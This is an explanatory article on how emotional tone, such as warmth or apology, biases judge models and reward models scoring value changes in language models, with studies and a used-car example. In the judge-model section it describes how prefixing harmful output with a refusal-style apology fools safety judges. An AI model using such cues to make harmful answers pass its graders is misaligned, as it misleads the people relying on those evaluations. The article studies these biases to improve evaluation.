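# Separating Emotional Tone from Moral Judgment When Evaluating Value Changes in Language Models

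## Tone, moral judgment and how value changes are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, advise people on many subjects, including what they ought to do. Developers therefore try to give the models better values. They train the models on examples of good conduct, write standing instructions for them, or alter their internal workings, then score the models' answers to see whether it worked.

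Attempts like these often change a model's tone as well as its recommendations, making its answers kinder, more cheerful or more apologetic. If the people or programs grading the answers respond to tone, the score can go up even when the recommendations stay the same.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a man is selling a used car whose gearbox slips on cold mornings. The buyer is coming in the afternoon, when the engine will be warm and the fault won't show. The seller asks a chatbot whether he can keep quiet about it. Here are four answers he might get.

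| | Tell the buyer | Hiding it is fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "I can see how much you need this sale, and I'm sorry it's so stressful. Do tell the buyer about the gearbox, though. They're relying on you for the facts." | "You've clearly looked after this car, and it's lovely that you're even worrying about this! You don't have to mention the gearbox. Good luck today!" |
| **Curt** | "Tell the buyer. They're relying on you for the facts." | "Don't mention it. Checking the car is the buyer's job." |

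Anyone grading for honesty towards the buyer should rank both answers that tell the seller to disclose the fault above both answers that permit concealment. In an invented example, a grader who values both honesty and warmth gives every answer four points, adds two if it recommends disclosure, and adds three if it is warm. The warm answer that recommends disclosure gets nine points. The warm answer that permits concealment gets seven, which ranks it above the curt answer that recommends disclosure, with six.

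Rewarding warmth can distort a model's average score even when honesty counts for more. If the grader's bonus for warmth is cut to one point, she ranks all four answers correctly. She then gives an average of 5.6 to a model that is always curt and recommends disclosure in 80 per cent of such cases. If training makes the model always warm but it now recommends disclosure in only half the cases, its average rises to 6.0 even though its advice has got worse.

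### The words for what changed

The table's rows differ in *tone*, the emotional manner of a text (warm, cold, cheerful, apologetic, angry) apart from what it recommends or asserts. Its columns differ in *moral verdict*, the judgment that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required. Tone is a *confound* here, meaning a factor that changes along with the thing under study and could explain the result instead.

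*Valence* is narrower than tone. It means how positive or negative an emotion, word or internal state is, so "delighted" has positive valence and "ashamed" has negative valence. *Warmth* is the degree to which a text leads readers to infer friendly and trustworthy intent. An apology may read as warm even though it is full of negative words, so warmth and valence don't always match. Warmth is more likely than valence to mislead anyone measuring honesty, because a warm text suggests trustworthiness. For example, the warm, permissive answer sounds trustworthy even though it helps the seller betray someone's trust.

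*Stance* is whether a text supports or opposes a claim or an act, whatever its tone. A text can take a stance without making a moral judgment. For example, "Don't hide it, he could sue you" opposes concealment without calling it morally wrong.

Ordinary "sentiment analysis", the automatic sorting of texts into positive and negative, does not separate valence from stance. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, had three language models label the same tweets separately for sentiment, emotional valence and stance. The sentiment labels mostly followed the valence labels. On 2,390 tweets about politicians that people had already sorted by stance, asking directly for stance matched the human labels best. Burnham estimates that a researcher who wanted opinions but asked for sentiment would get the right label at most about two-thirds of the time. The study used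 political tweets, not moral advice, so applying its result to moral evaluation is an inference. But someone who asks a model whether an answer is "positive" about honesty could similarly get a label for the answer's emotional tone instead.

A *value change* is a lasting difference in a model's moral verdicts, in the reasons it gives weight to, or in what it does. A model that recommends disclosure only in one conversation, because the user asked for stern advice, has not changed its values in this sense. The definition includes reasons because the same verdict can rest on different ones. "Tell the buyer, who is relying on you" and "tell the buyer, you'll sleep better" reach the same verdict about the gearbox, but their reasons might support different verdicts in the next case. This is why some researchers test for moral competence, which means giving acceptable answers because of the morally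 relevant considerations.

### From intervention to score

Several steps separate the decision to improve a model's values from the final score, and emotional tone can affect each of them.

1. **Training examples and instructions.** *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, so that its outputs come to resemble them. If the people who wrote the principled examples also wrote them gently, the model picks up principle and gentleness together. Standing instructions have the same problem: "be caring and ethical" is a request for two things.

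2. **Preference data.** These are records of which of two responses a person or model preferred. Someone who picks the warm, permissive answer over the curt, principled one leaves a record of the choice and no record of why.

3. **The reward model.** This is a model that learns from preference data to give a response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model towards responses that score well. If raters leaned towards warmth, the reward model can learn the lean and pass it on.

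4. **Steering vectors.** Some researchers skip the retraining. A steering vector is a direction that they add to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to change its behaviour. One way to find such a direction is to compare the activations for two sets of texts, say honest answers and dishonest ones. If the honest texts are also the more cheerful ones, the direction will carry some cheerfulness. Matching the texts may not be enough either, if the model has a shared internal axis for good and true.

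5. **The test questions.** A questionnaire that asks a model how far it agrees with "I care about other people" invites a warm model to score well without facing a single hard case. Emotional wording in a test scenario can also shift the answer.

6. **The grader.** A *judge model* is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Whether a judge model or a person does the grading, tone and verdict arrive in the same piece of text and leave as one number.

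The problem gets worse when tone biases training and evaluation in the same direction, which can happen. If the raters who supplied the preference data and whoever grades the resulting model both prefer warmth, training makes the model warmer and the grader then scores it higher for that warmth. These errors don't cancel out, so collecting more ratings from the same kind of rater doesn't remove them.

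### Where emotion fits in moral judgment

All this treats tone as a source of error. A reader might fairly object that moral judgment may be entirely emotional, in which case a grader who responds to feeling is doing the job properly.

The family of views behind that objection is called moral sentimentalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) opens with the story of a French handyman who spends a whole day fitting a skylight, without pay, for a neighbour he barely knows. The neighbour eats lunch without offering him any, and later passes up an obvious chance to return the favour. Most people feel something against the neighbour and also think he behaved wrongly. Sentimentalists hold that these two reactions are connected and that the feeling is primary. Some mean that feelings explain why people make moral judgments, and others that the judgments consist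 at least partly of feelings. Still others hold that moral facts depend on our feelings, or that we come to know moral facts through them. A philosopher can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

If even one of the stronger versions is right, a grader who felt nothing for the deceived car buyer would be missing something, and removing all emotion from an evaluation would make it worse. But the classical sentimentalists did not trust raw feeling. David Hume noticed that we sympathise more with people who are close to us, yet can approve of the virtues of strangers and even enemies. He thought we do this by correcting our first reactions, taking a common point of view that leaves out our own interests and present mood. Adam Smith thought we make the same correction by imagining an impartial spectator. A grader who has just been charmed by a friendly paragraph is having the kind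 of first reaction that Hume thought needed correcting.

The best-known psychological theory to come out of this tradition is the social intuitionist model. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) proposed that moral judgments usually come from intuition, which he defined as the sudden appearance in consciousness of a judgment, with a good or bad feeling attached and no awareness of any steps leading to it. People mostly reason afterward, to defend the judgment. In his famous example, a brother and sister have sex once, in secret, with contraception and without regret. Most people condemn this at once, give reasons that the story has already ruled out, and still condemn it when they run out of reasons.

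Haidt's model has four main links. Intuition produces a judgment, and the person then searches for reasons to support it. When the person offers those reasons to others, they persuade, if at all, by triggering new intuitions in the listener. People are also influenced simply by knowing how their friends have judged. Haidt allowed two rarer routes as well. People sometimes reason privately to a judgment that goes against their intuition, or form a new intuition by imagining themselves in someone else's place. He stressed that the model describes how people judge and does not prescribe how they should.

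Two findings that Haidt collected bear directly on the car seller. One is the halo effect, where people who like a non-moral trait in someone, such as good looks, also credit that person with kindness and good character. The other is a shortcut from research on persuasion, roughly "I agree with people I like". Both findings concern how people judge other people, so applying them to people who grade a chatbot's answers is a guess, though not a far-fetched one. If Haidt is right about reasoning, a grader's written explanation ("I preferred this answer because it was more respectful of everyone involved") may be a defence put together after the choice, in which case it cannot rule out that the grader chose the answer for its warmth.

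Critics of the model argue that people who can't state a reason may still have been responding to one. The philosopher Peter Railton has pointed out that the siblings in the story were running a real risk of emotional harm, whatever the narrator says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that Haidt's quick flash of liking or disliking does not distinguish moral disapproval from any other kind. We dislike many things that we don't think are wrong. This gap in the theory is close to being the whole problem for anyone scoring value changes, because a grader's liking and moral approval may come from the same quick reaction.

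Joshua Greene's dual-process theory ties emotion to a narrower range of moral judgments. He argues that fast, automatic processes tend to produce deontological judgments, which people naturally justify by rights and duties, while slow, deliberate ones tend to produce consequentialist judgments, which weigh costs and benefits. The standard example is a runaway trolley heading for five people. Most people would hit a switch to divert it towards one person, but most would refuse to push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Greene explains the refusal by arguing that the push sets off a strong, automatic emotional response that slower thinking rarely overrides.

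Guy Kahane disputed the theory, arguing that the fast and slow processes correspond to intuitive and counterintuitive answers, whichever moral theory those answers fit. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants in which experimenters had encouraged or hindered deliberate thinking. The effect was in the direction Greene predicted, but it was only 0.06 of a standard deviation and fell just short of statistical significance. Rehren intentionally excluded emotion, so his result counts against the claim about slow thinking but doesn't test the claim about emotion.

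Psychologist Norbert Schwarz's affect-as-information account fits the grading problem most closely. It holds that people treat their feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging. This is often sensible, because the thing they are judging is often what caused the feeling. It misleads them when the feeling came from something else and they don't notice, so the error should disappear once the source is obvious. In one experiment, people put an arm into something slimy and then judged moral cases no more harshly than usual. The experimenters suggested that the slime was too conspicuous for anyone to mistake that disgust for a moral reaction.

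Rationalists reply that moral judgment comes mainly from reasoning. Joshua May, whose case the encyclopedia sets out, argues that people rapidly apply general principles about intention, harm and personal involvement, often without being aware of it, and that emotion mainly helps or hinders this process. Much of his argument is that *incidental* emotions, those that the object of judgment did not arouse, have only small effects on verdicts. Sentimentalists answer that their main evidence is the match between what we condemn and what makes us angry anyway, rather than the effects of incidental emotions. On the rationalist account, that match looks like a coincidence. Sentimentalists can also agree that people reason about the facts first, but hold that a person still needs a feeling to get from the facts to a verdict.

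### Whether a stray feeling moves a verdict

Researchers have tested disgust most often, because a bad smell can produce it without any wrongdoing. In the first published experiment of this kind, participants were hypnotised to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain harmless word, and they judged misdeeds more severely when the description contained that word. Other experimenters got similar results with a foul-smelling spray, dirty desks and a revolting film clip.

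The effect shrank when Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* Disgust made moral judgments harsher by 0.11 of a standard deviation overall, 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. After a statistical correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate was −0.01. One of the most striking single results came from a 2011 study of 57 people, which reported that a bitter drink made moral judgments harsher by more than a full standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated it in 11 studies with 1,137 participants and found little or no support for the effect.

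The dispute isn't over, though. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) put the effect at 0.40 across 101 studies. That figure is hard to compare with Landy and Goodwin's because nearly half of the studies were correlational, many of those measured how easily disgusted a person generally is, and the search covered only peer-reviewed work, which leaves out the kind of study where Landy and Goodwin had found almost no effect. For disgust that an experimenter induced, the estimate was 0.30, though results varied enormously between studies. The effect was about zero (−0.03, from eight studies) when the disgust had no particular target and people were judging someone else's conduct, but 0.68 when the disgust was aimed at other people. This contrast weakened when Salvo and colleagues removed outliers, but it suggests that what a feeling is about matters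 more than whether it is present.

There is less evidence on pleasant feelings, the kind a warm chatbot is likely to produce. *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2018) reports six experiments with 727 people. Unrelated happiness made people less sensitive to moral norms but did not change their sensitivity to consequences. Sadness and anger had no significant effect. These results don't show that a happier grader would be more lenient about deceiving a buyer, because the dilemmas set a moral norm against the greater good and the seller's case involves no such conflict.

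The evidence that a stray mood has much effect on people's judgments is weak. Tone could still bias a grader, because it is part of the answer she is assessing, and she has every reason to think her good feeling is about the answer. The halo effect is therefore a closer comparison than a foul smell sprayed in the room.

### Emotion that tracks the facts

The useful distinction is between emotion that responds to morally relevant facts and emotion that is unrelated to them. A rough test is to change the facts and ask whether the emotion should change too. Suppose an answer to the seller expresses alarm that the buyer might lose drive on a winter road. The alarm would be pointless if the gearbox were sound, so it responds to a morally relevant fact. "Good luck today!" would be equally apt with a sound or faulty gearbox, so it doesn't show whether the model gives weight to the buyer's safety.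 The alarm may show that it does, and an evaluation that ignored it might lose that information.

Some cases are harder to classify. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) added emotions to first-person accounts of contested acts without changing the acts themselves. For example, someone buys a pedigree puppy "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the most susceptible model, positive emotions raised the rating by an average of 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. The shifts were much smaller in GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest models tested, both since superseded.

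Remorse raised the ratings instead of lowering them, although it is a negative emotion. Saim and Jiang call this paradoxical, but suggest it happens because remorse signals an admission of wrongdoing. If so, remorse is relevant information about the person, and a reasonable judge might count it when deciding how much to blame them, though it is less clear that it should make the act itself more acceptable. Four human raters judged 100 of the cases, and negative emotions did not consistently lower their ratings, which rose slightly on average. Four people are too few to settle how humans in general respond, but some of them seem to have treated fear or regret as relevant to the case.

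A related difficulty is that an answer's kindness can itself be judged morally. Haidt defined moral judgments as evaluations of a person's actions or character against virtues that a culture treats as obligatory, and most cultures treat kindness as one of them. A fifth reply to the seller might read, "Tell the buyer. Only a crook would need to ask." The verdict is right, but the reply insults a man who was checking whether he was about to do something wrong. A grader who marks it down for cruelty is not mistaken, though she may be answering a different question from the one the evaluator meant to ask.

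Whether tone is a confound therefore depends on the question being asked. An evaluator who wants to know whether training made the model more likely to tell sellers to disclose defects has to hold warmth fixed or measure it separately. But if the question is whether the model treats the people who consult it decently, warmth is part of the answer. The model's verdict can then bias the measurement, since a seller who hears what he hoped to hear may well report that the chatbot was kind. If an evaluator asks only which response is "more ethical", each grader has to choose between these two questions, and the evaluator can't tell from the scores which one they chose.

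## How judge models reward tone

Evaluators often use a judge model to grade answers because it can compare thousands in the time a person needs for a few. The halo effect and Haidt's account of quick intuitions describe human graders, but a judge model can pick up a similar bias from its training text.

### What a judge model reads and returns

A judge model receives one block of text containing the evaluator's instructions, the user's question, one or two answers, and sometimes a few examples of grading. The judge usually scores a single answer, say from 1 to 10, but when there are two it chooses between them, or declares a tie if the instructions allow one. Some evaluators also ask for a short explanation.

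In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) say that a judge's verdict should depend only on Q, how well each answer does the task. In practice it also depends on Z, features of the answers that are irrelevant to the task, and on C, the text around the answers in the prompt. They call a judge biased if its verdicts shift systematically when Z or C changes and Q stays fixed. A judge that overlooks an arithmetic mistake has made an error, but it isn't biased in this sense. In the car seller's case, warmth belongs to Z if the evaluator asked only about honesty towards the buyer.

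A judge can come to depend on a cue (Z) because it often appears alongside the quality being judged (Q). Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so "I'm sorry" is a fair sign of a safe answer. Suppose that 80 per cent of safe answers and 10 per cent of unsafe ones open with an apology. A judge that looks only for the apology, and guesses when both answers or neither have one, will pick the safer answer 85 per cent of the time. Training on such pairs puts little pressure on a model to learn anything better. Checking the judge against human labels on similar pairs won't expose the shortcut either, because it agrees with most of the labels. Addressing the problem requires examples in which the cue no longer predicts the quality.

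### An apology in front of an unchanged answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, broke that link for judgments of safety. Trained safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxic language, sexually explicit material and child sexual abuse material. One prompt asked for ten tweets saying that chemtrails are real. Five chatbots answered the prompts, and their answers formed 2,303 pairs, half of them about child sexual abuse material. Eleven judge models, all now old, then chose the safer answer in each pair or called a tie. Their instructions included an example of a tie, between an answer and a wordier version of it, and a request not to explain their choices.

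The experimenters added one sentence to the start of an answer containing ten tweets: "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." They changed nothing else, so the judge model received an apology followed by the tweets.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran two tests with these altered answers. In the tie test, the judge compared each original answer with the same answer plus an apology. The *net win rate* is the percentage of comparisons won by the apologetic version minus the percentage won by the original. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a judge that always calls a tie or splits its votes evenly scores zero. The second test compared answers from two different chatbots, as an ordinary evaluation would. They added the apology to every answer from one chatbot and measured how much its win rate changed, then did the same with the other chatbot and averaged the two changes. This average is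 the *win-rate shift*, which should also be zero. In both tests, they showed the judge every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first answer would not distort the result.

| Judge | Net win rate of the apologetic twin | Win-rate shift (points) | Agreement with human raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 68 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 12 | 69 |
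| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | 70 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 65 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 68 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 62 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated a harmful answer as safer when an apology came first. Eight other judge models had a bias of 39 points or more in the same direction. Command R had about as strong a bias against the apology, and Command R Plus had almost none.

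The shifts between real chatbots are much smaller because their answers usually differ in other ways besides the apology. One may refuse where the other complies, for example. When two texts are identical except for an apology, even a tiny bonus for it decides every comparison. The tie test therefore measures how reliably a judge favours the apology, but it is a poor measure of how much weight the judge gives it. A judge that scores safety out of ten and adds half a point for an apology would choose the apologetic version of two otherwise identical answers every time. But if a chatbot's answers trail by less than half a point in only 12 of every 100 real pairs, adding apologies to all its answers raises its win rate by just 12 percentage points.

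Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that cues such as apologetic language sometimes affect scores by more than the gap between two models. A developer whose training only made a chatbot more apologetic could therefore report the result as a gain in safety.

The added sentence, "I cannot respond to this", also states a refusal that the rest of the answer contradicts, and the judges may have been rewarding that statement rather than the tone. Another edit supports this reading. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ended an answer with a friendly offer to help with anything else, win rates between chatbots moved by 2 points at most. In the tie test, the offer gained 10 points with one judge and lost 17 with another. So friendliness without a claimed refusal did not consistently help with these judges on safety questions. The nearest moral equivalent would be a reply to the car seller that opens with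 "I'm sorry, I can't help anyone hide a defect" and then explains how to hide it. The safety result suggests that a judge of ethics might reward such a reply, but this is a guess.

The last column of the table matters when choosing a judge model because evaluators usually validate judges by checking how often they agree with people. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human raters more often than Command R Plus did, but it was much easier to sway with an apology.

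### Emotion words in the case being judged

The apology experiment changed the answer under review, while Saim and Jiang's emotion experiment changed the moral case by telling the judge how its narrator felt. The emotion experiment is closer to moral evaluation, but a narrator's feelings are not the same as an answer's tone.

The main set consisted of 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion for each situation from a list of twelve and added them using stock phrases such as "Out of anger". It was instructed not to explain the emotion. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, had the largest average shifts in its ratings, +1.21 for positive emotions and −1.15 for negative ones. The shifts were +0.92 and −0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, +0.47 and −0.45 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and only +0.12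 and −0.24 for GPT-5.1. However, negative emotions slightly raised the ratings of two mid-sized models, and positive ones slightly lowered those of Gemini-3-Flash.

GPT-5.1's ratings are steady partly because the averages combine emotions that have opposite effects. Remorse raised ratings even though it is a negative emotion. Relief, a positive one, often lowered them, perhaps because a person who feels relieved seems to have expected trouble. When Saim and Jiang left out remorse and relief, GPT-5.1's shifts roughly doubled, to +0.23 for positive emotions and −0.47 for negative ones. Compassion raised ratings the most, while anger and disgust lowered them.

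A rating can shift without changing the moral verdict, so Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four. In one group, the speaker feels justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Each claim gives a different reason, which is their anniversary, her birthday, his brother's death or her having cheated on him. The dataset labels two of the reasons reasonable and two unreasonable. The researchers added the same emotion to all four claims, which gives a judge no reason to reorder them. Yet the average ratings of the reasonable and unreasonable claims switched order in up to 20 per cent of the groups. Llama-3.1-8B reached that rate with negative emotions, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at 3 or 4 per cent. Because the formula counts any change of order, some reversals may have corrected a wrong ranking.

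Only one of the four human raters followed the models' pattern of raising ratings for positive emotions and lowering them for negative ones. But all four raised their ratings for remorse, so the models' treatment of remorse may reflect a belief people share.

The prompt probably enlarged the models' shifts. It showed the plain, positive and negative versions together and asked the model to consider how much the added emotions changed the act's acceptability, which could easily imply that the emotions should change it. An evaluator who submits one answer at a time avoids that implication and might see smaller effects.

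### Newer judges mark emotion down

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure *sentiment bias*, meaning changes in verdict caused by an answer's emotional tone. Both concern the general quality of answers, so applying either to moral evaluation is an inference. Their results seem to conflict on how serious the problem is because the two benchmarks differ in which answer carried the emotion.

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For the sentiment test, they used a language model to remove emotional wording from the better answer and add some to the worse one. They then measured the share of each judge's initially correct verdicts that became wrong. This was 3.0 per cent for Kimi-K2-Instruct, 5.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 8.3 for o4-mini and 22.3 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specially for grading, had the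 highest rate, at 51.4 per cent. The rates for seven reward models were between 4.7 and 14.9 per cent.

Length and position affected many of the same judges more than tone did. Length misled o4-mini in 30.5 per cent of the cases it had first judged correctly, and putting the worse answer first reversed 25.4 per cent of Kimi's correct verdicts. But this comparison may understate the effect of tone on strong general-purpose judges, because Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which another strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the human ranking after the rewrite. This check was meant to catch rewrites that had changed the quality of an answer. It removed about a fifth of the sentiment pairs, possibly including some in which the emotional tone had swayed Gemini.

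*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested newer judges, comparing seven ordinary judge models with eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted choice and write no text. The sentiment test used 150 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote either the clearer answer or the other one in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

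The measure is the share of verdicts that changed after an edit, minus the share that changed when the judge received the same prompt twice. The table gives it per 100 verdicts, separately for tone, length and position.

| Judges | Emotional tone, on either answer | Padding on the better answer | Padding on the worse answer | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 7 | 16 | 37 |
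| GPT-4o | 30 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Five judge models of 2026 | 29 to 38 | 10 to 19 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Eight typed decision models | 24 to 39 | 2 to 14 | 0 to 10 | 8 to 24 |

Position bias has almost disappeared from the newest ordinary judges, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but they still have a sentiment bias, which unexpectedly works against emotional answers. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97 to 30 per cent, well below chance, and the typical typed decision model's fell from 99 to 42 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed when the worse answer was rewritten instead. The bias was weaker against cheerfulness than against other emotions. After a cheerful rewrite of the better answer, 56 per cent of the typical 2026 judge's verdicts stayed the same, compared with only 20 to 25 per cent after an angry, fearful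 or sad one.

This explains the milder result on JudgeBiasBench. Zhou and colleagues always gave the emotion to the worse answer, so their test can only detect judges that reward emotion, and a judge that dislikes it passes easily. The two studies suggest that strong judges seldom prefer a worse answer because it is emotional, but often reject a better one for that reason. When a model's values change, tone can therefore also cause a judge to miss an improvement. For example, if training made a model both more honest and more effusive, such a judge could give it a lower score.

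There are reasons not to rely too heavily on that finding. One of the angry rewrites begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a pupil who asked about the price of two cars might fairly call that a worse answer. The two answers in each pair differed mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite can easily spoil. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only rewrites with clarity held fixed could show how much of the effect is due to tone. They also found that some rewrites changed the verdicts of nearly all the judges and others changed almost none, as one would expect if certain rewrites had made the answers substantially worse. People also expect a different manner from moral advice than from arithmetic, so a judge that penalises cheerfulness in a sum might well reward it in a reply to a worried seller.

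### Tone inside the judge

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for such biases in the judge's activations. They had judges score single answers from 1 to 10, with and without seven kinds of surface change, and recorded the activations of three open models as they read. Each kind of change shifted the activations in a characteristic direction. Adding that direction while the judge read an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the judge read an altered answer undid most of the change in score. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

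Emotional tone was among the weakest of the seven. On Llama-3.1-8B, negative wording lowered the average score by 0.07 points and positive wording raised it by less than 0.2, while a note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered it by 1.56. However, the "positive" wording seems to have consisted of neutral, scholarly terms, so it barely tested the effect of warmth.

In a more general test, Xu and colleagues distinguished negatively altered answers from unaltered ones with a classifier based only on the judge's activations. The classifier reached about 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it worked even when the judge's score had not changed. Predicting whether the score would drop was harder, at 0.82 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A judge's activations can evidently reflect a cue that doesn't affect its score, so finding a trace of tone in them doesn't prove that tone changed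 the verdict.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore tone. None of these studies compared judges with and without that instruction, so the evidence is indirect. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to disregard the order and length of the answers, but the typed decision models still favoured one position, and the 2026 judges still marked down a padded version of the better answer. They did not run the judges without this instruction, so it may have helped somewhat. An instruction about tone would also require the judge to decide what counts as tone, and a judge that discarded alarm for the buyer's safety would lose a moral reason.

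Asking judges for an explanation isn't much protection either. The ordinary judges in that study wrote one before each verdict, and their accuracy still collapsed. Typed decision models offer another possible safeguard, because they give a probability with each verdict and an evaluator can send the close ones to a second judge. This makes sense for most cues, which reversed 30 per cent of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3 per cent of those above 0.9. But emotional tone on the better answer also overturned confident verdicts, which the evaluator would not send to a second judge.

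Panels of judges work when their members are biased in different directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels that decided by majority vote. The best one combined Command R Plus, which resisted most cues, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which leaned towards opposite positions. This panel was much steadier than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected it. The effect of apologies seems to be due to Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B both favouring the apology, which gave it a majority. Newer judges may be no more independent of one another, in which case adding more of them would mostly repeat the same mistakes. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, when emotional tone reversed one 2026 judge's verdict, it also reversed another's on the same prompt 81 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when the first judge's verdict did not change.

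Debiasing training has produced the largest measured improvements. Zhou and colleagues added wrong answers with a prominent cue, such as emotional wording or a confident manner, to ordinary preference data. Across all the cues in their benchmark, this reduced the share of correct verdicts that turned wrong from 26.9 to 10.8 per cent in a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B. The same training without the added answers reduced it only to 20.7 per cent. In a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 9.3 per cent after debiasing training and 31.2 per cent after conventional training.

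After debiasing, the reward model chose correctly in 77.2 per cent of the original pairs and 83.7 per cent of the altered ones. A judge that had learned to ignore the cues should do about equally well on both. The reward model most likely learned to count the cues against an answer. The extra wrong answers in its training always carried them, and in most of the benchmark's tests of style the worse answer carries them too. If so, the warm reply that tells the seller to disclose the fault would now lose marks for its warmth. Moving the cue to the better answer, as Lukassen and colleagues did, would show whether this explanation is right.

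Training also covers only the cues that someone thought to include. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. A stronger model rewrites wrong answers to appeal to known biases, then reads the judge's explanations of its mistakes and proposes new biases from them. The program keeps a proposed bias if rewriting answers to match it raises the judge's error rate on a separate test. It found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models, including a preference for novel information. Some of these may be noise, because the program counts any rise in errors.

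Lai and colleagues then trained two of the models on preference data that contained the rewritten answers. Mistral-7B's overall error rate fell from 14.3 to 13.3 per cent, whereas training on the unmodified data had raised it to 20.6 per cent. On safety questions, however, the debiased model erred in 20.2 per cent of cases, compared with 13.6 per cent for the untrained model. This matters to anyone considering the debiased model as a judge of ethics, because resistance to changes in tone is of little use if the model gets worse at recognising harm.

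The remaining proposal is to ask a narrower question. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest, for example, asking whether an answer contains misinformation instead of which of two answers is safer. They didn't test the idea, but the reasoning is sound enough. A judge asked which answer is more ethical can use anything that tends to accompany ethical answers. If the judge is instead asked whether an answer tells the seller to disclose the gearbox fault, the correct reply is the same for the warm and curt versions. Similarly, Burnham found that asking directly for the stance of political tweets worked better than asking for their sentiment.

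Splitting a broad question into parts does not eliminate tone bias, since a criterion like helpfulness still leaves plenty of room for tone to affect the answer. Lukassen and colleagues also asked the typed decision models about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail separately, and averaged the replies. Emotional tone still biased all eight models, although the average penalty in one of them, Clef, fell from 0.28 to 0.10 in probability.

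To write a properly narrow question, someone has to decide in advance which advice is right. That is easy for the gearbox example but much harder for the contested Reddit cases. A narrow question also measures only the moral verdict, not the reasons behind it.

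## How tone enters preference data and reward models

Unlike a judge model, which grades an existing chatbot, a reward model is used to train one. Warmth can affect a reward model's scores either because raters like it or because it tends to accompany something else they like.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and ranks things that people compare two at a time. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

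P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of one point makes it 73 per cent, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the choices in the preference data are as probable as possible.

In a hypothetical example, raters compare 100 pairs of replies to people in the car seller's position. In each pair, one reply recommends disclosure and the other permits concealment. One of the two is also warm and the other curt. The writers tended to phrase good advice kindly, so the reply recommending disclosure is the warm one in 80 pairs.

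| Reply recommending disclosure | Pairs | Times preferred, if raters ignore tone | Times preferred, if raters like warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Curt | 20 | 16 | 12 |

A very simple reward model could add *a* points for recommending disclosure and *b* points for warmth. For the raters who ignore tone, the best fit is *a* = 1.39 and *b* = 0, which is correct because they choose disclosure 80 per cent of the time in both rows. For the raters who like warmth, it is *a* = 1.30 and *b* = 0.90. These values describe their taste accurately, but in training they would give a curt chatbot as much extra reward for becoming warm in every reply as for recommending disclosure in 69 more cases out of every 100.

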